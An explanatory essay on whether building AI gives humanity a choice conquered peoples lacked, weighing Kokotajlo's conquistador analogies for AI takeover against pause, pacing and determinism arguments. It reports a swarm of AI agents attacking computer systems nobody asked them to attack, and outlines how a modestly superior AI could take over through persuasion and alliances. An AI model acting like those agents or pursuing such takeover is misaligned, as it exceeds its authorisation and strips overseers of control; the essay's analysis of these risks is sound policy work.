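# Does building AI ourselves give humanity a choice that conquered peoples lacked?

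## The argument that building AI ourselves gives us a choice

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare a takeover by advanced AI systems with the conquest of one human society by another. These conquest analogies reason from what happened to conquered or colonized peoples to what advanced AI might do to humanity. An obvious weak point in the comparison is that people build AI themselves, in companies whose names are public and in data centers whose locations are mostly known. The Aztecs could not stop Spanish shipwrights from building ships, and did not know that the shipyards existed. If the people building AI came to see a danger, one might expect them to stop, or at least to build something else.

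The physical side of building AI is easy to document. Training a model, the process by which it learns from data, takes a great deal of computing, which companies do in very large buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, compares the power draw of one H100, a widely used AI chip, to that of an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of these chips uses about as much power as a small city, gives off distinctive heat and shows up on satellite images. Such sites are also few. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) counts 391 AI-oriented facilities in published plans for 2030, with 73 percent of their power capacity in the United States. The count is only as reliable as those plans, and no one has disclosed who will operate one of the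 largest campuses, in Pennsylvania. Still, no conquered people had a comparable list of the ports where its conquerors were preparing their ships.

Most of the worry concerns frontier AI models and the companies that build them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The frontier therefore moves as models improve, and whoever controls it this year will not necessarily control the same capabilities a few years later, when more companies may be able to reproduce them.

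### What conquest analogies are used to show

A good example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 blog post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Kokotajlo, a researcher who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued against the simple view that a new AI, starting in a laboratory with almost no money or resources, could take over only with god-like technology that made it stronger than the rest of the world combined. He did not try to show that AI would be hostile.

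Kokotajlo offered three counterexamples. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, aiming to take an empire of several million people. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage, and had to fight his way out of the capital. He returned for the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and ambushed and seized the emperor at what the emperor thought was a peaceful meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. By 1513 he had carried out a plan from 1506 to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

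From these cases Kokotajlo inferred that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even if it

- begins with a tiny fraction of the world's resources,
- has technology and cunning that are better than its enemies' but not by much,
- knows little about the place it is invading, and
- is quarrelling internally the whole time.

An AI would then not need self-replicating nanobots. Better software for drones, cyberattacks, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough. Kokotajlo also suggested that the war might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots. The side with AI advisers could win, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave four months later, describes military takeover as largely a diplomatic process in which the newcomer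 persuades people to obey, wins one contest at a time, and brings the allies from each victory into the next contest.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail when he wrote the post, and that one set of cases is suggestive but proves nothing about AI. Readers objected that he had underrated disease. He first conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. Afonso's case is his best answer to the objection, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese.

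A more serious limit seems to be that Kokotajlo looked for successful conquerors, so his cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed. When a listener at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. This gap in the evidence does little to weaken his own conclusion, because he claimed only that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think, and a few real examples can support that.

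All three stories begin with the strangers already on the coast or at the border. The post makes no argument about whether anyone could have kept them from setting out, and the objection from human control is about that earlier stage.

### The argument in four steps

In this objection, the displacer is the party that takes over the power or resources another society held, such as the Spanish in Mexico or, in the feared future, advanced AI. Recognition is the point at which people who could act believe the displacer is a serious threat. The steps of the argument are below, each with the questions that test it.

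1. *Conquered peoples could not prevent their conqueror from arising.* This is a claim about history. It fails wherever a society invited, armed or created the group that later displaced it.
2. *Humanity controls whether and how it develops AI.* This depends on who the word "humanity" refers to, on whether incentives leave anyone free to decline, and on whether the ability to build AI can stay in a few hands.
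3. *Whoever sees a threat and controls its source will act.* Dangerous or valuable technologies that people have held back in the past count in its favor. Competition counts against it, because a company or state that stops may only hand the lead to a rival. So does dependence, the condition in which withdrawing a technology would cost its users more than they are willing or able to bear.
4. *So recognition of the AI threat will lead to action.* This is a prediction, and what companies and governments did after the public warnings of 2023 to 2026 is the most direct evidence on it.

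The conclusion follows from human control over AI and the rule that people act on threats they control, without the claim about conquered peoples. That claim gives a reason to set the historical record aside. If the Aztecs failed because they had no access to the source of the danger, their failure is not evidence about people who do have access. If historians found societies that had such access and were displaced anyway, this would not refute the conclusion, but it would remove the main reason for discounting the precedents.

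The word "act" is also too vague. A company that adds one more safety test after a warning has acted, and so has a government that convenes a summit, so the conclusion could come true even if nobody prevents anything. How much action the argument can support depends on what kind of control people have, and the claim about human control doesn't distinguish between several kinds.

### Control over whether, how and pace

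Control over whether AI is built is the power to prevent AI of a given kind. Control over how it is built is the power to shape its design and safeguards. Control over pace is the power to set the speed of its development. Whoever builds AI can have some of these kinds of control without having all three.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would give governments control over whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is built. It relies on chip makers' sales records, inspections, satellite images and power consumption to find the large data centers. With those tools and the backing of states, inspectors could block a forbidden kind of AI without having any say in how developers design legal models. Governments have signed no such treaty, so this control is only a proposal so far.

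Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds roughly the view that developers can control how AI is built but not whether it is built. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices about which safeguards to install, how carefully to train a model, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. Yet he also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, but that would remove only one of several builders. Amodei has a stake in this judgment because his company sells AI, but it is coherent to hold that a developer can have a large say in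 what its own models are like and very little in whether powerful AI exists.

Developers can lose even their control over how a model behaves. They have that control until they release the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds to a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can close a model once it has been opened. Users can remove its safeguards with further training, and the developer can no longer see what they are doing.

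Anthropic also provides an example concerning the pace of development. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model and uses the most compute. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay in which he says the delay will last at least six weeks. He says the main reasons are to secure the weights better and to improve alignment, which means making the model's behavior match what people intend. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single developer can therefore set its own pace, but it can't slow its rivals by doing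 so, and the delay postpones the model rather than cancelling it.

The people closest to the work, however, do not think anyone controls the pace of the whole field. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Frontier developers as a group set how fast frontier AI advances, but the signatories argue that any company or country would lose too much by slowing down alone, so no member can use the group's power.

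### Pause and pacing

A pause halts the development of more capable AI, by one developer or by all, while pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) made this distinction explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, when he argued for pacing in September 2026. He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. One of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. By this definition, Anthropic's six-week delay was pacing, despite the word "pause" in the LessWrong headline.

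*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how pacing might work in practice. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's illustration, a company keeps selling AI while it cuts that research from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 percent to 51 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent a takeover.

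Lifland (2026), their colleague at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, goes further. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Research and development would resume only if the talks fail, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Evidently, someone can draw a conquest analogy and still believe that humans can influence the outcome.

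### Prevention and strength

The contrast with conquered peoples is about prevention, so it applies before AI exists or can do much, whereas Kokotajlo's argument applies after that. Both can be right, because people may be able to avoid building an AI that they couldn't defeat once it was built.

During the conquest of Mexico, Cortés's Spanish superiors had formal authority over him but failed to stop him. Kokotajlo recounts that Cortés defied them by invading, and that they sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him. They might have kept him in port earlier, but by the time their soldiers landed, he held the Aztec emperor hostage and had an army with experience of the country. He surprised the new arrivals, beat them, and took the survivors into his own ranks.

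People would keep some advantages over an AI they had built. For example, they would know where the data centers were and could cut the power. How long these advantages last depends on how widely the models have spread and how much else runs on them. If Kokotajlo is right that a modest edge can be enough, people would need to establish control early, and recognize the need for it even earlier, before the systems have shown what they can do. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to the harm.

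## The case that people can decline, delay or redirect AI

For years, many of the people most worried about advanced AI gave little thought to stopping anyone from building it. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies where AI is heading, thought this was a mistake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she caricatured the conversation she kept hearing. In her version, people spend a decade and a half trying to design a superintelligence good enough to protect the world from the dangerous kind, and give up because it is too hard. When someone suggests preventing the dangerous kind, they answer that this would mean coordinating too many people.

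Grace used "slowing down" broadly, to include reducing the overall speed of progress, moving people and money from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until people are highly confident that they are safe. People who did these things would have some control over how fast AI is built, how it is built and, at least for a time, whether it is built. Grace was unsure whether anyone should try them soon, though she guessed that they should. Her main claim was that the idea of slowing down deserved as much ambition as people were already giving to the technical problem of making AI safe.

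### Why people dismissed the idea

Grace had collected many reasons for not trying to slow AI. Three came from the blogger Scott Alexander: a slowdown would fall mostly on careful American developers and leave the lead to reckless ones, worldwide coordination is very hard, and campaigning against AI research would antagonize researchers whose goodwill the safety community needed. Other people told her that delay would only put off death by a few years, or that regulators understood too little to write useful rules. Some thought safety research works best just before dangerous AI arrives, so any slowdown should wait until then.

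She also suspected people of having motives they were less ready to defend. Some hoped AI would come in time to save their own generation from dying. Others found the research fascinating or disliked siding with the Luddites. The phrase "slow down AI" also made people picture sabotage and terrorism, so they quickly dropped the idea.

Grace tentatively guessed that people were treating any nonzero force as unlimited. They saw no value in a rule that couldn't stop every dangerous project or a delay that couldn't last forever. They assumed that slowing AI would be difficult without estimating how strong the commercial pressure was or how much a given law would slow development. She wrote that if they had approached technical safety research the same way, they would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up. The comparison exposes a double standard, but it isn't evidence that slowing AI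 is feasible, since both projects could be hopeless.

She found the worry about antagonizing researchers weak because so many of them shared her concern. The median machine learning researcher in the survey she cited put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a later survey, from 2024, by Grace and others of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. A researcher can want that and still oppose a slowdown, so the survey is better evidence of widespread worry than of support for restraint.

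### Ordinary ways to slow a technology

Many of the dismissals rested on technological determinism, the view that human choices do little to change the course of technology. Grace answered that people build very little of what they could build. For example, probably nobody has made a machine that sprays excrement into its owner's eyes, because nobody wants one. She argued that an AI that would very probably destroy the world whenever someone used it would be worth no more to its maker than that machine, so people would have no underlying economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake.

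Most AI developers expect their products to be valuable, so Grace also needed cases where the rewards looked large. She listed technologies that people had slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, from nuclear energy to human cloning. Other valuable technologies developed slowly even though nobody was trying to slow them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. Grace guessed that "people make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces they face are weaker than most suppose. Penicillin is weak evidence that this holds for AI, because few people in 1928 knew how valuable the mold was, whereas investors are already putting enormous sums into AI.

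Her list of ways to slow AI contains little that is dramatic.

- Researchers can decline to work on more capable models, and try to persuade colleagues and funders to do the same.
- Funders can move money from building large, poorly understood systems to understanding them.
- Laboratories can publish less of what helps their competitors, or agree in advance on precautions for specified situations.
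- Journals can record who made a discovery and hold back the details.
- Governments can restrict the production and sale of chips.

None of these needs a world government, and most would have some effect even if only some people took part. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that emerging technologies develop toward uses that make money, but that laws change which uses those are, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He objects to letting Amodei's industry police itself. His objection is about who should choose, so it assumes that someone can.

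People can also coordinate without a treaty. Grace observed that the whole world avoids eating sand because almost nobody would gain by eating it and almost everybody knows this. People who find Victorian clothes attractive still don't wear them in the street, because others would think it odd. If AI were bad for whoever built it, good information might prevent much of what a treaty would, and social disapproval or similar laws in different countries might prevent some of the rest. But unlike eating sand, building a new AI model may earn its maker a great deal of money for years before the model harms anyone, so people who know about the danger can still disagree about whether to build the next one.

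Grace was also not very worried about ignorant regulators, because slowing an activity down takes far less understanding than making it go well. Clumsy rules slow things down every day, usually by accident. This is a fair answer for anyone who only wants delay, but it doesn't help those who want governments to steer developers toward safer designs, because that does take understanding.

### Whether building first helps

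Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, uses a simple model to answer an argument she often heard, that someone worse would build AI if careful developers held back. In an ordinary arms race, weapons cost one unit and the side with more of them takes ten units from the other, so each side does better by building regardless of what its rival does. If building AI destroys everything, however, both sides lose their ten units when either one builds, and the builder also loses the unit it spent. A rival's plans then give a developer no reason to build, because winning the race brings the same disaster. Grace adds that one side can win an arms race by pulling ahead, but that the AI itself may win an AI race.

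This argument applies to a developer who expects disaster from its own AI as well as from its rival's. Grace acknowledged that few people are that pessimistic, and that at lower odds of disaster it can be in a developer's interest to race if its rival is racing.

In 2026 Alexander argued against SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the strategy of quitting a dangerous AI project and warning the public, and defended developers who think they could do better than their rivals. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarizes the plan that Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, the companies most serious about safety race to widen their lead. Near the dangerous point they pause together, put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it just before the others catch up. Buterin objects that both sides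 in a typical conflict believe they are in the right, so racing because one is the good side would be a bad policy for everybody to follow.

The plan also needs a lead long enough to do the safety work. Grace had already written in 2022 that winning is futile for safety-minded designers if they have no way to make their AI safe enough to survive.

Alexander does not deny that people could stop. Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a less drastic step than stopping for good, in which one company halts its training runs, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei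 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, goes further and holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on the people who keep building.

### Control over how AI is built

Amodei thinks that developers can make the risks very small without stopping. In his November essay, he relies on careful training, inspection (looking inside a model to see what it is doing), and a willingness to hold models back. Developers can inspect a model to check whether the training worked, but a company gains little from finding a fault if it releases every model on schedule anyway. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that other people build carelessly or use for harm.

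A careful company controls only its own models, so Amodei needs a way to spread its safety practices to other companies, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This evidence is a chief executive's account of his own company's hiring. He also acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence on the others, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company may therefore have to give up some control over the pace of AI development to influence how others build it.

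In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good practice and moderate caution will keep the risk acceptable. The complaint seems fair, because developers' choices can change the size of the risk even if no available choice would make it small, just as a skilled surgeon can improve the odds of an operation that remains dangerous.

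Amodei's own September essay gives a reason to doubt current methods. He describes how a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Similar but less severe incidents, he says, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He concludes that developers need more time for safety work. This fits his general view, but it also means that developers do not yet have as much control over their models' behavior as that view requires.

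### Control over whether AI is built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of AI for more than two decades. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, it will kill everybody, however careful the developer is. In their view, the choice that matters is therefore whether to build it at all.

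Yudkowsky had earlier seemed to deny that people had even this choice. Grace quotes him as writing that people can't just decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving. He expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He thought that if the powerful developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline. His one exception was a complete worldwide halt to progress in computer hardware and software. A worldwide ban on superintelligence is an attempt to come close to that halt.

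*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, says research should aim to put humanity in a position to restrict dangerous AI, or even halt all frontier work, if there is enough political will.

Amodei and the MIRI writers therefore agree that people can affect how AI turns out. Amodei believes that developers can make AI safe but that stopping everyone is infeasible. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that governments could stop everyone, and that developers are far from able to make superintelligence safe. Much of the dispute is about how long the safety work would take. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland does not think that a year or two would be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. He says that making the risk very small would require many years of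 slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks that an international agreement is probably necessary.

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He read Amodei's first essay on pacing as a proposal to slow to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is apt if the fog stays equally thick, but Amodei argues that developers can now see further ahead. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes developers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. The case for slowing down rather than stopping therefore depends partly on whether those lessons will carry over to much more capable systems, and doubt about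 that is a reason to stop.

### When delay is worth having

This case does not depend on people preventing dangerous AI forever. Grace thought that they probably could not, and that huge efforts might gain only a couple of years. But she pointed out that even one year gives the world eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of that time well. Relations between countries shift, and public opinion can move fast, as it did in February 2020. She also quoted a conjecture by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people will obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless research and development effectively cease. Even if that is true, it does not settle when people will obtain these capabilities or how well prepared they will be.

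Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that safe development depends on three things: progress in safety research, the ability to judge how risky the next step is, and the ability to restrain development when safety research has fallen behind. He argues that people will fail to make AI safe if each generation arrives before they know how, even if AI systems are doing most of the safety research. He says that someone who admits this could happen but rules out restraint is planning to die if it does. He wants people to develop the ability to restrain AI now, so that they can use it if stronger evidence of danger appears.

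A pause also needs a way to end. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Countries would find green-lighting especially hard to arrange, because an international body that evaluates models might need access to algorithms its members want to keep secret.

Some ways of buying time could do more harm than good. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power or unwisely give ground to authoritarian states. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* warns that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would have enough power to risk creating a permanent authoritarian society. This is a serious objection to a worldwide chip authority but a weak one to a researcher turning down a job or a company postponing a model, so the case for delay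 is stronger for some measures on Grace's list than for others.

People also disagree about whether a pause would ever end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum and would be difficult to restart, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this kind of fear hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If wolajacy is right, pausing may be unwise, but people have more control over AI than determinists suppose, because they could end its development even by accident.

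### Ability and willingness

A skeptic could accept most of this and still argue that people lack control if nobody has a motive to use the options they have. If every chief executive expects to get rich by continuing and to be ruined by stopping, their ability to order a halt may matter little.

The usual reply is that being able to restrain AI is different from being willing to. *The Closing Window* (2026), another MIRI paper, examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later want to. A government that could close the data centers on its territory today, but prefers not to, might change its mind after an election or a frightening accident. If it did so only after the chips and the knowledge had spread everywhere, it would be unable to restrain AI and no better placed than the Aztecs were.

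People's willingness to slow AI down does change. In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down. By September 2026 he was calling for it, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and the swarm of agents had alarmed him. People can also be willing to slow down before they are able to, like the 1,386 people who have now signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

This reply supports the claim that people control the development of AI, but not the prediction that they will act once they recognize a threat. Grace's essay is evidence against assuming that they will. The people she described believed that AI might kill everyone, and many had given their careers to the problem, yet for years they hardly considered slowing AI development.

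It is also harder to distinguish inability from unwillingness when people are penalized for acting. An executive who halts a project may lose investors, then staff, and finally the job, and a successor can reverse the decision. That executive can stop the project for a day but perhaps not for a year. Apparent unwillingness is then partly a lack of power, and how often this happens depends on the incentives that AI developers face.

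## The case that incentives have already settled the outcome

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and manner, whatever anyone decides now. They argue that everybody who develops technology has as little real choice as an executive who would be ousted for halting a project. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to the ship's captain people like to imagine, who can pick a destination and steer around storms. People can put barriers in the stream by banning some technologies and promoting others, but on their view it will still reach the valley floor.

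Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, an automation company. In their launch announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, they promise simulated workplaces, tests and training data that will enable "the full automation of the economy". Their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. They gain if talented people believe that automation will arrive whether or not they help build it. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, though not to think it wrong.

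### From repeated invention to inevitability

Technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. People in the industry call this structure the "tech tree", and Barnett and colleagues argue that inventors discover it rather than design it.

Part of their evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminum with an electric current. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom they quote, thought that independent repeated discovery was the normal pattern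 in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Cortés reached Mexico, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, money, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that any society with that problem will tend to find it.

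This evidence is about invention, and people sometimes decline to use what they have invented. Barnett and colleagues argue that they can do so only when they lose little by refusing. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job for nearly the same price. No substitute came close to nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. People have held back from human cloning, but Barnett and colleagues think it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers its users quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They expect AI to raise productivity in almost every activity, so a nation that refused it would soon fall far behind.

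They apply the same reasoning to the kind of AI that companies build. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. AI that replaces workers should therefore eventually outcompete AI that only assists them. They conclude that the only real choice left is whether to speed up full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

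The advice to join in also assumes that full automation would be good. Barnett and colleagues think it would be, because they expect it to bring great wealth and cures that could extend billions of lives. Someone who thought automation was inevitable but harmful would have good reason to delay it. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago points out that Barnett had earlier guessed there was a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. Barnett and colleagues expect governments, investments or charity to support people who can no longer earn a living. Drago thinks this would leave everyone dependent on the goodwill of whoever ends up with the money.

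### How competition selects technologies

Barnett and colleagues do not explain in much detail how incentives can lead people to a result they dislike. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist, proposed a mechanism in 2015 and described it again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer.

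Technological determinism had a poor reputation among the scholars who trained Dafoe. Most of them were social constructivists, who study how the ideas and interests of particular people shaped technologies such as the bicycle or the airplane, and who find many dead ends and little inevitability. Dafoe noticed that scholars who looked closely at daily decisions tended to reach constructivist conclusions, while scholars who looked at centuries tended to reach determinist ones. He thinks both can be right. Someone who studies ripples will explain the movement of water by wind and thrown stones, but would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who has noticed that high tide follows the moon.

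He also separates several ideas that people lump together as determinism:

- *Technological politics.* People build their political aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, helped cavalry reach rioters quickly.
- *Technological momentum.* A system that people have already paid for is hard to leave. American cities spread out around the car, and it is now difficult to give them dense centers where people can walk.
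- *Unintended consequences.* Each invention has effects that nobody foresaw, so neither human choices nor a fixed structure decides where history goes.
- *Autonomous technology.* Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s, such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, treated technology as a force with a direction of its own, which people serve.

Dafoe wanted to explain the long trends that impressed Ellul and Winner without treating technology as if it had a will. Opponents of determinism liked to say that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe answers that military and economic competition forces people through it. Any group may ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group, even if nobody wants the outcome. Dafoe mentions evidence that the typical person became less healthy after the invention of farming, and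 such competition would explain why farming spread anyway.

The pressure can be economic as well as military. In a case Dafoe takes from the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain long kept small local power systems, which suited its preference for local government, but moved to a national grid when the extra cost became too great. Governments also adopt new weapons before anyone attacks, because they can foresee losing a war without them. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology faster when competition makes them fear attack or coercion.

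This account holds only if the technology gives its adopters an advantage and rivals are close enough to use that advantage. Japan, an island country, could do without firearms for about two centuries before American steamships arrived in 1853. Dafoe also thinks that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although governments still respond to claims that a rival is getting ahead. So competition may decide which ways of life survive in the long run but still leave a society generations to live differently.

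Outcompeting rivals also doesn't guarantee survival. In his thesis, Dafoe placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a civilization can beat its neighbors and then ruin the land it lives on. AI that displaced its makers would be a similar case, since competition could reward each step toward building it until the winners themselves were displaced. Dafoe's mechanism therefore makes the fear of being trapped by incentives more credible, but it doesn't support Mechanize's view that people should be glad about where the incentives lead.

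Dafoe still thinks effort is worthwhile, but he wants people to direct it where the system will not simply counteract it. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it toward the ones they prefer. Researchers worried about safety developed the method, but companies needed something like it to make a usable product, so it might have arrived only about two years later without those researchers. He still considers safety research a very good investment, especially on problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve in time, such as future models that hide their true aims. He compares this to inventing the seat belt before the car.

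### What repeated invention can show

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, Gray would probably have patented something very like it. Likewise, an AI researcher should usually expect that resigning would not prevent a particular discovery. But simultaneous discovery is not evidence that the telephone would still have appeared in 1876 if a law had stopped everyone from working on it. A worldwide restriction on AI would resemble that law, and the history of patents is hardly any evidence about its effects.

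The paired inventors also had much in common. Hall and Héroult lived an ocean apart, but they had learned much the same chemistry and both had access to electric current. Their matching inventions show that people with the same knowledge and equipment are likely to invent the same thing at about the same time.

A list of things that people invented twice also has a sampling problem, much like Kokotajlo's list of successful conquerors, because it leaves out everything people could have invented but did not. Drago gives examples of long delays. Greek craftsmen built a geared device to track the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made a machine of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete stayed lost for nearly two thousand years.

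Barnett and colleagues have better evidence about AI itself. From the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, they infer that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe gives a reason to expect such short gaps. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks, the kind of program that modern AI uses, long before computing was cheap enough for them to matter. If nobody had thought of them by then, cheap computing would have let any doctoral student experiment until someone did. So a breakthrough has to wait until computing is cheap enough, but is unlikely to come much later than that.

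This is a stronger argument than the telephone example because it explains the timing. But it implies that the date depends on the supply of compute, which people can influence by restricting chips or paying for more of them. Two years is a short gap in the history of technology, but in Amodei's view it would be enough extra time for safety work to matter a great deal.

### The wheel in Mexico

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations made independently. But the peoples of Mesoamerica, the region that includes central Mexico and the Maya lands, had the wheel and hardly used it. Drago recounts that they put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Yet they had roads, including raised limestone causeways built by the Maya. One causeway ran almost straight for more than sixty miles, and the Maya may have packed the surface down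 with stone rollers. By then, people in Europe and Asia had been driving carts for thousands of years.

Some historians explain this by the lack of animals fit to pull a cart. Drago is not convinced, because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and the Aztecs already made slaves carry goods. He adds that the Incas in South America had llamas but loaded them with packs instead of harnessing them. However, he does not show that handcarts would have worked better than porters on the routes porters used, and even if llamas can pull carts, using them that way may be a poor method of moving freight over mountains.

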